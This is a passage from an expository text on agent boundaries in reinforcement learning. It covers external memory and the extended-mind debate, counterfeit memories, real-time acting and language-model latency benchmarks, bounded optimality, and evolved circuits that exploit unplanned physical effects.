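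The cart can't observe whether it is carrying anything. Between the two ends, it gets the same observation on the way out, when it should go right, as on the way back, when it should go left. A deterministic policy that uses only the latest observation can't do both, so it never completes the trip. A cart that picks its direction by tossing a fair coin at each location between the ends will complete the trip eventually, but takes 32 moves on average instead of eight.

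One bit of external memory solves the problem. The cart can set the bit to 1 or 0, and every observation includes its current value. The following policy then works:

| The cart sees | Bit is 1 | Bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading point | Go right | Set the bit to 1 |
| In between | Go right | Go left |
| Loading point | Set the bit to 0 | Go left |

If the bit starts at 1, the cart moves right four times, changes the bit, and moves left four times. This takes nine steps, which matches the optimal length in the experiments.

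The rule in the table has no memory. Peshkin and colleagues compare it to a person who writes a grocery list, ties a string around a finger or leaves a book by the door. They call such behaviour stigmergy, a term for how the results of an insect's activity prompt further activity.

They describe the bit and the rule as two components of one agent. We could also count the bit as part of the environment without changing how the cart drives, which is another instance of Jiang's movable boundary. The agent's policy depends on the history if the bit is inside the agent, but only on the latest percept if the bit is outside. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy for the inner agent makes the whole system behave optimally. Because the cart can set the bit at will, Sutton and Barto's rule of control would let us put it inside the agent, but only as long as nothing else can change it.

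### Writing and learning to write

There are two ways to let an agent write to memory. One adds writing actions. For $L$ bits, this takes $L$ extra actions if each flips one bit, though in the experiments the single bit had one action to set it and another to clear it. The other combines every ordinary action with every possible content of the memory, which multiplies the number of actions by $2^L$. A cart with two moves and ten bits would have 2 + 10 = 12 actions under the first design and 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 under the second.

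The multiplicative design lets the cart move and write in the same step, so it needs only eight steps. Under the additive design, every write delays the reward by a step, which reduces the reward's value by a tenth if $\gamma$ is 0.9. Peshkin and colleagues still usually prefer the additive design because it keeps the number of actions small. They point out that most algorithms can remove the penalty by not discounting the steps spent on writing.

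Learning this policy by trial and error is harder than writing it down, because the bit has no meaning at first. A 0 indicates a load only after the cart has learned to clear the bit at the loading point, and clearing it there is useful only after the cart has learned to turn left when it sees a 0.

Peshkin and colleagues compared two learning methods from the 1990s, SARSA and VAPS. SARSA estimates the reward that follows each action after each observation. VAPS, which Baird and Moore had recently introduced, can adjust the probabilities of actions directly. On the five-location problem, the two performed about equally well over 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. Most runs settled on the nine-step solution, but a few found it and then lost it.

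The researchers then added a second loading point, where picking up the load led to a punishment at the end. VAPS consistently came close to the best policy, but SARSA did not. After a punishment, the version of SARSA they used assigns equal blame to every choice on the trip. VAPS assigns blame in proportion to how much more often the cart made each choice than expected under its policy. For a wrong turn taken once with a probability of 0.05, the difference is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. For a routine move taken once with a probability of 0.95, it is 0.05, so the wrong turn gets 19 times as much blame. The researchers designed this problem to favour VAPS, so the result illustrates a weakness of SARSA but doesn't show how often it matters.

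### A folded page

The cart has actions whose only purpose is to write, but people also leave records without meaning to, such as footprints in the snow. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) try to cover both kinds of record. They call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that a different observation came earlier. In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page to mark her place in a book. Whenever she sees the folded page, she must have seen it unfolded before, so the folded page is an artifact of the unfolded one.

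Their Artifact Reduction Theorem says that if a history $H$ contains an artifact, we can delete one earlier observation without losing any information about the next one. If $H'$ is the shortened history and $O_{t+1}$ the next observation, then

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H')$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The proof divides the information in $H$ into what $H'$ provides and what the deleted observation adds to it. If we delete the unfolded page and keep the folded one, the deleted observation adds nothing, because $H'$ already implies it. If a history contains several artifacts of different observations, we can delete one observation for each.

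The definition requires only that Alice saw the page unfolded at some earlier step, but the proof also requires the folded page to show which step that was.

The definition also includes useless artifacts. The cart always starts at the unloading point, so seeing the loading point guarantees that it saw the unloading point earlier. This makes the loading point an artifact even without the external bit. But the cart needs to know whether it has already been to the loading point, and the view between the two points doesn't guarantee that it has. Once the cart follows the policy in the table, that view together with a 0 guarantees that it has been there.

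On the other hand, the definition excludes records that are useful but slightly unreliable. If somebody else folded one page in a hundred, a folded page would no longer be an artifact, although Alice could still rely on it almost as much. Martin and colleagues agree that external memory need not be certain, but leave partial information to later work.

### A path across the grid

One way to test whether artifacts help a learner is to compare agents of different sizes, measured by the number of adjustable weights. An agent passes this test for externalised memory if it sees an artifact and does at least as well as a larger agent of the same design that does not see it. The difference in size is an upper limit on how much memory the agent has externalised.

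The agents have to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Each cell has its own faint pattern of random black pixels. Each agent sees its own cell and the eight around it, but can't see walls or the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the start. In some versions, a visible path leads from the start to the goal.

Martin and colleagues ran every agent thirty times with different starting weights. The simplest ones predict the value of an action as a weighted sum of the pixels. On average, they reached the goal this many times:

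| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path visible | Agent's own fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

An agent that could see the path and had 16 weights per action outperformed one that couldn't see it and had 64, by more than three to one. By the test, the agent externalised at most 64 − 16 = 48 weights per action. A few horizontal and vertical pixels of the path are enough to indicate a good move, so the agent doesn't need to recognise all 169 cells.

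The effect is large, but the comparison changes both the number of weights and how much of the picture the agent sees. Each weight belongs to one pixel, so an agent with 16 weights sees only the central 4 by 4 pixels. About a tenth of the pixels in the patterns are black, so roughly one cell in six has no black pixel in that area and looks the same as the other blank cells. Without the path, the small agent therefore has trouble telling where it is as well as learning what to do there.

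The shortest path is also a doubtful example of memory. The experimenters drew it, and it shows the way to a goal the agent has never visited. Any good signpost would pass the test. Martin and colleagues conclude that reading may be more fundamental to external memory than writing, but one could equally conclude that the test measures help from the environment in general.

The trail in the last column is closer to a memory because the agent makes it by moving, and it gradually fades. No reward encourages the agent to leave or follow it. For the trail, the result was statistically significant only at 256 weights, where the agent with a trail beat the agent with 400 weights and no trail. But the agent with 256 weights also beat the one with 400 when neither had a trail, so this is weak evidence that the trail replaced any weights. There is better evidence that a trail helps somewhat, since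 average rewards were higher with a trail at every size.

The researchers also tried four other drawings: a path eight steps longer than necessary, a random path, a misleading path that heads for the goal and then veers away, and a set of landmarks. The simple agents passed the test in at least one comparison with each drawing. DQN agents, which use a small neural network, passed with every drawing except the misleading path. That path still raised their average reward at every network size, but no smaller network with the path significantly beat a larger one without it. The researchers did not test DQN with the fading trail, because DQN learns from a store of old experience and could not learn a good policy while the picture kept changing.

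### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers had already argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that something outside the head can be part of someone's memory. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too.

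We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They also imagine a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. If the two men have different beliefs, the difference is in their notebooks.

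One could reply that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address when he reads it. Reinforcement learning would normally describe him this way, with opening the notebook as an action and the page as an observation. Clark and Chalmers consider this explanation needlessly complicated, since every account of what Otto does would need the same extra step. They make a similar point about a Scrabble player who rearranges her tiles to find words. We could describe her through a long series of inputs and actions, but we wouldn't if she did the rearranging in her head.

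The economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon had also suggested treating the two kinds of memory alike, but by counting biological memory as an external resource that the real inner processes search. Clark and Chalmers suspect that this would make the mind too small for most people's tastes. The inner agent of the load-unload problem is small in this way, since it consists of a table with six entries.

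Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person can look up as memory. Otto's notebook meets four conditions: he consults it whenever it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, trusts them automatically, and put them there because he once accepted them as true. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last condition is necessary.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2010) reject the inference that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he is closely connected with it. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is closely coupled to the muscle but isn't part of it. In their view, whether something is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is, and cognitive processes must involve content that doesn't come from social convention, such as the content of a pattern of firing neurons. The words in a notebook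 get their meaning from convention. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

The nerve example shows that coupling alone is not enough. But the case for Otto also relies on the claim that his notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory, and no one would say that a nerve plays the role of a muscle. The dispute is then about whether playing the same role is enough. Reinforcement learning can't settle this, because its definition of an agent requires only a policy. The cart's bit gets its meaning from how the table uses it. If we swap 0 and 1 in both the bit and the table, the cart behaves the same, whichever side of the boundary the bit is on.

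Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude from the debate that an agent can learn to remember something internally or learn to use a notebook for the same purpose, and that the notebook can be preferable even if the agent could do without it. People do long arithmetic on paper because it is easier, although it may take more steps. But learning to write notes is difficult for the same reason as learning to tidy a desk, and the usual learning equations make it harder by treating the effects of hidden information as noise. The cart faced a small version of this difficulty when it had to learn what its bit meant.

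They also propose a way around the coupling-constitution objection. A simple learner computes the value of an action by multiplying features, which describe what it perceives, by learned weights. Harutyunyan and colleagues regard the features as the outside and the weights as the inside, and make both complex numbers, which have a phase (an angle) as well as a size. Coherence, the good coupling they want agents to seek, is the alignment of these phases. If a feature and a weight both have size 1, the real part of their product is 1 when their phases agree and 0.5 when the phases differ by 60 degrees.

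In this calculation, it doesn't matter whether a memory is a feature or a weight, so they argue that the question of coupling or constitution is irrelevant. Adams and Aizawa could accept the calculation and still say that it describes a coupling. The proposal does not yet have experimental support.

### Counterfeit memories

Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto believes an entry that somebody else put in his notebook. They answer the worry that someone could tamper with the notebook by saying that a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, which concedes that neither memory is safe.

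AIXI does not face this problem, because its definition gives it a perfect record of its history. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) remove this guarantee. In their model, the environment returns an entire history at each step, and the agent takes it as its memory. The history may be genuine or counterfeit. They assume that the agent has unlimited computing power and that the environment cannot alter the agent's program, a risk they treat separately.

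Such an agent can check its memory to some extent. If its policy is deterministic, it can calculate what it would have done at each point in the recorded past. If the record shows a move left where the policy prescribes a move right, the record is false.

An environment can tamper with the memory and still pass this check. Suppose it lets the memory grow normally for ten steps, deletes the last five, changes the last remaining observation, and then repeats the process. Every recorded action is still one the agent would have taken, because each action depends only on the observations before it. After 1,000 steps, the environment has changed about 100 observations, and the agent remembers only about 500 steps.

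A reliable watch would reveal the missing steps, so the environment must invent a past of the right length, which requires predicting what the agent would have done in it. Orseau and Ring argue that this is possible with a reinforcement learner like AIXI, because in some environments it stops exploring and its behaviour becomes predictable. An environment can therefore deceive it any number of times. They argue that an agent that seeks only knowledge is harder to deceive, because nobody can predict its actions consistently, so an environment can make only finitely many changes that pass the check. They do not fully prove these claims, and they mention a gap in the last one, which is that the environment might be able to transform a genuine history into a false one without predicting anything.

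They do prove that randomness can be necessary. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the environment gives it the same memory after each of its first two steps. From the third step on, the environment gives a reward of 1 if the action differs from the one at the second step. Otherwise it gives no reward and the same memory again. A deterministic agent always takes the same action given the same memory, so it never gets a reward. An agent that tosses a coin gets ½ per step on average. Similarly, the cart without its bit got stuck under any fixed rule but eventually got home by tossing a coin.

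An agent that knows its memory may be false has a more basic problem. It doesn't know what it has done or what time it is. To judge how likely its present memory is, it has to consider how it would have acted in the past. Those actions would have depended on the memories it had then, which it must judge in the same way. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by averaging over every sequence of actions the agent might have taken, and they give more weight to simple environments and early times. They suspect there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

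Although this model moves the whole memory into the environment, it keeps a clean boundary, because no false memory can change the agent's policy.

### Notes in text files

Agents built on language models often keep their memory in files. A language model chooses its next words based on the text in its context, and when the context is cleared, it loses whatever it learned there. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed coding assistants on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring, and told them to be curious but gave them no task. Every hour, the researchers cleared the context and restored the island to its original state, so each agent kept only its files. One file recorded events, and another contained facts and techniques.

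After thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues tested the agents on four tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. The experienced agents generally did better than new ones. To find out whether the notes were responsible, the researchers edited them. Deleting the entries on a technique made an agent worse at the task that required it, while deleting a false belief improved its performance.

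These agents trust their notes much as Otto does. One of them recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed, and discovered its mistake only when it later came across the entry and tried again at a greater height. The check that Orseau and Ring describe would not have helped, because the agent had made the false entry itself. The check would not reliably detect the researchers' deletions either. The notes record only part of the past, so a missing entry need not contradict any recorded action. A language model that chooses its words partly at random may also act differently on the same notes, and Orseau and Ring left open how an agent with a random policy could verify its own history.

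## A world that does not wait: thinking takes time

Otto sets off for the museum a little later than Inga because he has to look up the address. Hutter's theory ignores such delays because its two machines wait for each other. Most simulators also wait for the agent. In *Thinking While Moving*, Xiao, Jang and colleagues (2020) describe the usual cycle, in which the program observes a state, freezes time while it computes an action, and then unfreezes time. They point out that nobody can pause a ball in mid-air while a robot decides how to catch it.

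In some real tasks, the environment stays still while the agent reasons. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls such environments synchronous and gives coding and most computer use as examples. Driving is different, because a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres while the agent thinks for half a second.

### The action already on its way

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, replace turn-taking with a rule that gives the agent exactly one time step to choose an action. During that step, the environment continues to change under the action the agent chose in the previous step. The new action takes effect when the next step begins.

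Under this rule, a Pong program can no longer choose the best action from the screen alone, because it also needs to know which action is pending. Suppose the paddle moves one row per step, the ball is about to arrive at row 5, and the screen shows the paddle at row 4. If the pending action is "up", the paddle will reach row 5 without further movement, so the program should choose "stay". If the pending action is "stay", the program should choose "up".

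Ramstedt and Pal prove that adding the pending action to the state solves this problem. If $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ is the action in force during step $t$, the probability of the next pair is

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first factor describes how the world changes under the old action, and the second describes how the policy picks the next one in the meantime. If we treat each pair as a single state, we get an ordinary MDP. A policy that takes turns with this enlarged environment produces the same states and rewards, with the same probabilities, as one that acts in the original environment in real time. Mathematically, this is an MDP with a constant one-step delay, which theorists had already studied.

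The conversion also works in the other direction. To describe chess in the real-time framework, we add to the state a bit that records whose turn it is, and let the position change only on every other step. The two frameworks can therefore describe the same things.

Enlarging the state makes problems bigger. With three possible actions, a delay of one step triples the number of states. A delay of ten steps leaves ten actions pending and multiplies the number of states by 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

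Acting in real time also makes learning harder. A new action doesn't affect the next reward or the next state of the world, only which action is pending, so a standard learner needs two updates to connect an action with its first effect. Ramstedt and Pal tested Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a leading method for continuous control, on simulated robots and found that it did worse in real time. Their own method, RTAC, has the one-step delay built in, and it learned much faster and earned more reward. On four of six tasks, RTAC in real time even beat SAC in paused environments. Ramstedt and Pal suspect this was because RTAC uses one neural network for both its actor and its critic, so its lead over SAC isn't due only to how it handles the delay.

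### An arm that keeps moving

A robot's delay is rarely exactly one step. In the model of Xiao and colleagues, the robot starts a new decision every $H$ seconds, and each decision takes $\tau$ seconds, during which the previous movement continues. The value of choosing movement $a_i$ at time $t$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\int_{t}^{t+\tau}\!\gamma^{t'-t}\,r(s(t'),a_{i-1}(t'))\,dt' + \int_{t+\tau}^{t+H}\!\gamma^{t'-t}\,r(s(t'),a_i(t'))\,dt' + \gamma^{H}V(s(t+H))\right]$$

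The first integral is the reward during the old movement $a_{i-1}$, before the new one can begin. The second is the reward during the new movement, and the last term is the value of everything that follows. Suppose a hand is moving towards a cup at 10 centimetres per second and is 5 centimetres away when the camera takes a picture. If choosing the next movement takes 0.3 seconds, only 2 centimetres remain when that movement starts, so a policy that commands another 5 centimetres will overshoot by 3.

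Xiao and colleagues prove that knowing the previous action and the selection time $\tau$ is enough to preserve the property on which Q-learning depends, that each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together. Since $\tau$ is hard to predict on a real robot, they also tried telling the policy how much of the previous movement remained when the camera took the picture. These are their results for a simulated arm that picks objects out of a bin, all with a small penalty for each step:

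| Mode | Successful grasps | Time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Stops before each decision | 91.5% | 121 s |
| Keeps moving, no extra information | 83.8% | 97 s |
| Keeps moving, knows the previous action | 92.7% | 87 s |
| Keeps moving, knows the remaining movement | 92.6% | 83 s |

The success rate without extra information has a margin of error of about nine points, so the gain in speed is better established than the loss in accuracy.

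On a real robot, the arm that stopped succeeded in 81.4% of its attempts and took 22.6 seconds for each. The arm that kept moving succeeded in 68.6% and took 11.5 seconds. Xiao and colleagues call these success rates comparable, although they differ by 13 points. If a failed grasp only wastes time, the moving arm is better, with about 3.6 successes per minute against 2.2 (ignoring the time between attempts), but the slower arm may be better if the robot breaks what it drops.

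Later robotics research shows the same trade-off. *PI-QT-Opt* (2022) reports that robot models learned faster and ended up performing better when the robot finished each movement before observing again. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) describes robots that compute while moving, use commands suited to their controllers and adapt their speed. They took 53–63% as long as a version that stopped to compute. Without the suited commands, their movements became jerkier, probably because the policy was working from old observations. But moving slowly can also cause failures. In a task of putting away a pen, slow grasping often left the robot with an unstable grip.

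### Language models on a running clock

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act. They produce it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so we can measure how long they think. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 30 web tasks and 20 games in which a late action can fail, such as bidding in a live auction or steering a snake towards apples. They used three clocks. The paused clock stops the environment while the model thinks. The wall clock lets the environment run for as long as the model takes. The token clock advances the environment by one second for every 64 tokens, so a faster computer gives no advantage.

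The gap between the paused clock and the others shows how much of a model's score depends on turn-taking. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks on the paused clock, 30% on the token clock and 14% on the wall clock. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70%, 34% and 24%. No model completed more than 44% on the wall clock.

On the paused clock, more reasoning helped all six models that Tang and colleagues compared. On the running clocks, it helped some and hurt others:

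| Model | Clock | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Paused | 62% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Token | 44% | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | Token | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paused | 42% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Wall | 16% | 8% |

With 50 tasks, a 14-point difference is only seven tasks, so the reversal matters more than the exact figures. In one game of Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that it had ten seconds to move, then spent 12.5 seconds and 1,501 tokens rechecking coordinates and ran out of time.

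Jev 1.13 answers in less than a second but completed only 8% of the tasks in all three of its attempts, so speed alone isn't enough. An AI judge attributed 41% of all failures on the wall clock to timing problems, including acting when it was better to wait. Most of the rest were unfinished attempts or errors in operating the interface. Humans completed 72% of the games, compared with 32% for the best model, but only 7% of the web tasks, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Astra. The web tasks have unfamiliar rules that people need time to read, so these scores depend on reading speed as well as reaction speed.

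*Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) varied the speed of the environment instead of the model. On 100 tasks at the highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra passed 8% with low effort and 9% with very high effort at normal speed. Slowing the environment raised its scores, with larger gains at higher effort, which supports the paper's conclusion that slow responses are the main cause of failure. But even with the environment running 64 times slower, Astra at very high effort scored 18 points lower than with the environment paused. At that speed, a 6.4-second response would take up only a tenth of a second of the task's time, so some of the difficulty seems to come from acting in an environment that changes at all.

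Researchers are trying to separate quick decisions from slow ones. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) describes games that keep running under the previous control while a model responds, so Mario may keep walking towards an enemy. The previous control is like Ramstedt and Pal's pending action, but the delay varies. The paper investigates how a slow model's reasoning can improve a fast model's decisions without delaying them. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) presents AgileThinker, which combines quick reactions with longer planning. It outperforms agents that use only one of these as tasks get harder and time gets shorter.

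An agent can sometimes think while it would be waiting anyway. A voice assistant in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) starts reasoning before the user has finished speaking. In 20 test episodes, this reduced the average delay before its reply by 19%. The reduction was 49% in tasks where the user mentioned the key detail early, such as the city in a question about the weather. The method saves only the thinking time that fits into the rest of the user's speech. The remaining speech was long enough for 88% of maths problems with a small, fast model, but for only 52% with a slower one.

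### When a second's thought pays

Since thinking takes time, we can treat it as one more thing an agent may choose to do. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, two AI researchers, developed this idea around 1990. They defined the value of a computation $c$ as the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the cost of the time:

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}[U(\text{best action after } c)] - U(\text{best action now}) - \text{cost}(c)$$

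Suppose that acting now is worth 10, and that thinking for one second gives the agent a 0.5 chance of finding an action worth 13. If it finds nothing, it can still take the action worth 10. After thinking, it expects 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.5, an improvement of 1.5. If the delay reduces the value of either action by 1, the value of the computation is 0.5 and the agent should think first. If the delay reduces it by 2, the value of the computation is −0.5 and the agent should act at once.

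Thinking has positive value here only because it may change what the agent does. If the agent were sure to take the same action afterwards, the second spent thinking would be a pure loss, however much the agent learned.

An agent that evaluates one computation at a time can make the wrong choice. Suppose acting now is worth 10, and each second of thought lowers the payoff by 1. One second of thought never finds anything better, but two seconds always find the action worth 13. Thinking for two seconds is then worth 13 − 2 = 11, which is better than acting now. But thinking for one second is worth only 10 − 1 = 9, so an agent that considers only the next second will never start. To avoid this, it has to compare whole sequences of computations, which takes much more work.

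The 0.5 in the example is also an unusual kind of probability. It measures uncertainty about the result of a calculation rather than about the world, since the agent may already have all the information it needs. Savage's ideal person, who knows the ten-thousandth digit of π, has no such uncertainty and would gain nothing by thinking. The same is true of AIXI, whose definition assumes a completed calculation.

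### Deciding whether to decide

Working out the value of a computation takes time too. Suppose the agent needs 0.6 seconds to work out whether one second of thought is worthwhile, and each second that passes reduces its reward by 1. If it then thinks, it expects 11.5 − 1 − 0.6 = 9.9, which is less than the 10 it could have had by acting immediately. Deciding whether to make this estimate would also take time, as would any decision about that decision.

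*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, discusses the statistician I. J. Good's proposal that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. For a chess program with a time limit for each move, this means examining exactly those positions that lead to the best move in time. But finding out which positions these are may take longer than simply choosing a move. Russell and Subramanian conclude that such an ideal is seldom useful as it stands, although rough versions work well in practice, such as the simple rules chess programs use to limit how far ahead they look.

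### The best program for a machine

Their solution is to judge programs instead of individual decisions. Let $M$ be a particular machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ in a given range of environments. A bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

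Here utility depends on what happens in the environment, including what happens while the program is computing. The definition therefore accounts for any utility lost while the program thinks, including while it thinks about whether to think.

Russell and Subramanian call a policy computable if some program eventually gives the right action, and feasible on a machine $M$ if some program on $M$ gives it at the right moment. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end computes the best move, but it loses on time because it doesn't limit its search to the time available. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2⁶⁷,¹⁰⁸,⁸⁶⁴ different programs. That number is finite, so at least one of the programs must have the best expected result under tournament rules.

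They can identify the best program in simpler cases. Suppose each second lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount $c$, and the agent can choose among decision procedures with quality $q_i$ and running time $t_i$. The best program runs only the procedure with the highest $q_i - c\,t_i$ and spends no time deciding which one to run. In the earlier example, acting at once has a quality of 10 and takes no time, while thinking first has a quality of 11.5 and takes one second. If $c = 1$, the values are 10 and 10.5, so the best program always thinks first. If $c = 2$, they are 10 and 9.5, so it always acts at once.

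The best program depends on the deadline. For example, a mail-sorting machine must put each letter in the right bin before the next one arrives. It has three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds respectively. If the deadline is always 8 seconds, the best program runs only the slowest procedure and scores 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time only three times out of ten and scores 0.21 on average. Running the procedures one after another, fastest first, scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the machine usually has some answer ready.

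Bounded optimality ends the regress within the agent by passing the problem to whoever selects the program. This helps if a designer can spend a month comparing programs that must later act within a second. But it doesn't help an agent in a situation its designer did not foresee, unless the program can learn. The best program also depends on the machine and the range of environments, so a faster processor may change which program is best.

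A limit on time is separate from a limit on memory. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent as one that has a finite number of internal states and updates its state after every percept. Such an agent can't store an unlimited history, but the definition doesn't limit how long an update may take, so an agent with four states has size four even if each update takes an hour.

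### What AIXItl's time limit repairs

Hutter's AIXItl considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ units of time per step. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come. AIXItl admits a program only if it finds a proof, of limited length, that the program never overestimates its reward. At every step, it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proves that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof.

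These limits ensure that AIXItl finishes each step in finite time, which AIXI cannot do. But AIXItl may have to run about $2^l$ programs for time $t$ each. If $l$ is 30 bits, less than four letters of text, and $t$ is a millisecond, there are about a billion programs, and one action can take 12 days. Each of those programs could have acted within a millisecond, so any of them could beat AIXItl in an environment with a one-second deadline. Hutter's guarantee therefore depends on the environment stopping while AIXItl computes.

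AIXItl has what Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality, meaning it eventually returns the action that would have been right when it began to deliberate. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. The $t$ in AIXItl's name is a time limit on the programs it runs, not on AIXItl itself, and AIXItl is not defined to weigh the benefit of running another program against the delay. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does count the time it spends searching for proofs, but it can also rewrite its own code.

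### Costs inside and outside the state

A fixed delay requires no change to AIXI. Its hypothesis class already includes environments that carry out each action one step late, and its history records the pending action. The state can include a varying delay if the agent can measure it, as with the robot arm's selection time. It can also include the battery charge used by a second of thought, as long as thinking for that second is an explicit action and choosing that action uses no charge.

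A delay that depends on how the agent computes its action is different. Suppose two driving programs choose the same action after every history, but one takes 0.1 seconds and the other takes 10. In the standard formalism, they have the same policy, so they have the same expected reward in every environment. But on a real road, the slower program hits a car that the faster one would have braked in time to avoid. We could build each program's delay into a separate environment, but then we could no longer replace the policy without also replacing the environment, so the two would no longer be mathematically separate.

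Russell and Subramanian keep the environment the same by letting it run on its own clock. In their model, a slow program has a policy that outputs "no action" while it computes. The two driving programs then have different policies, so the same environment can respond to them differently. However, many policies become impossible to carry out. "Analyse the whole scene perfectly and brake within 0.1 seconds" is a function from histories to actions like any other, and AIXI's formula searches over all such functions. The speed of an agent's processor determines which of them it can follow, but the processor is not part of the policy or the environment.

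## Evolved circuits that used signals nobody had designed

Besides taking time, a processor draws power, warms up and gives off radio waves, and none of these is an action in the theory's sense. The world can also affect the processor in ways that aren't percepts. Two experiments from around 2000 show how much this can matter. In both, an evolutionary algorithm designed electronic circuits by repeatedly recombining and mutating the best designs so far, and the researchers tested every design on real hardware instead of in a simulation.

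### The tone discriminator

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a reconfigurable chip, whose circuit a computer can change by rewriting the chip's settings. The chip consists of small cells that perform simple logical functions and pass signals to their four neighbours. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells with one input and one output. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how the cells were connected.

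The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson supplied no clock or other timing component. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the slower tone takes a millisecond to repeat, over 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The algorithm started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. The best random circuit produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best one was more or less copying its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson stopped after 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

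He then looked for the cells that mattered by tracing every wired path to the output, which eliminated about half of the circuit. Next, he held cells at constant values and kept each one that way if the circuit still worked. This left 32 cells that had to stay active, and some of them had no wired path to the output. Holding one of these constant usually caused only small faults, such as stray pulses. But one cell in the bottom right corner was essential, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suspected that it affected neighbouring cells through either the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

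Temperature also affected the circuit. During evolution the chip stayed within five degrees of 31.2°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures, the output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. The circuit could measure time only through the electrical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, overstates these results by claiming that the circuit worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions.

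Thompson also loaded the final population of circuits onto a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. He expected similar trouble on other chips of the same model, since their delays and capacitances vary slightly.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, tested this on modern chips. They loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of one model, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a difference of about 6%. An oscillator they evolved on one chip produced no output on two others and ran at a completely different frequency on a third. The evolved oscillator was already unstable on its original chip, where it missed its target frequency by up to 100 Hz, so a more stable circuit might have transferred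 better.

### The radio

Layzell built a board of electronic switches that could connect ten transistors in many ways. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator without capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's timing. Almost no random transistor networks oscillate, so he also rewarded strong output signals, even if they were only noise, to give the algorithm an easier start.

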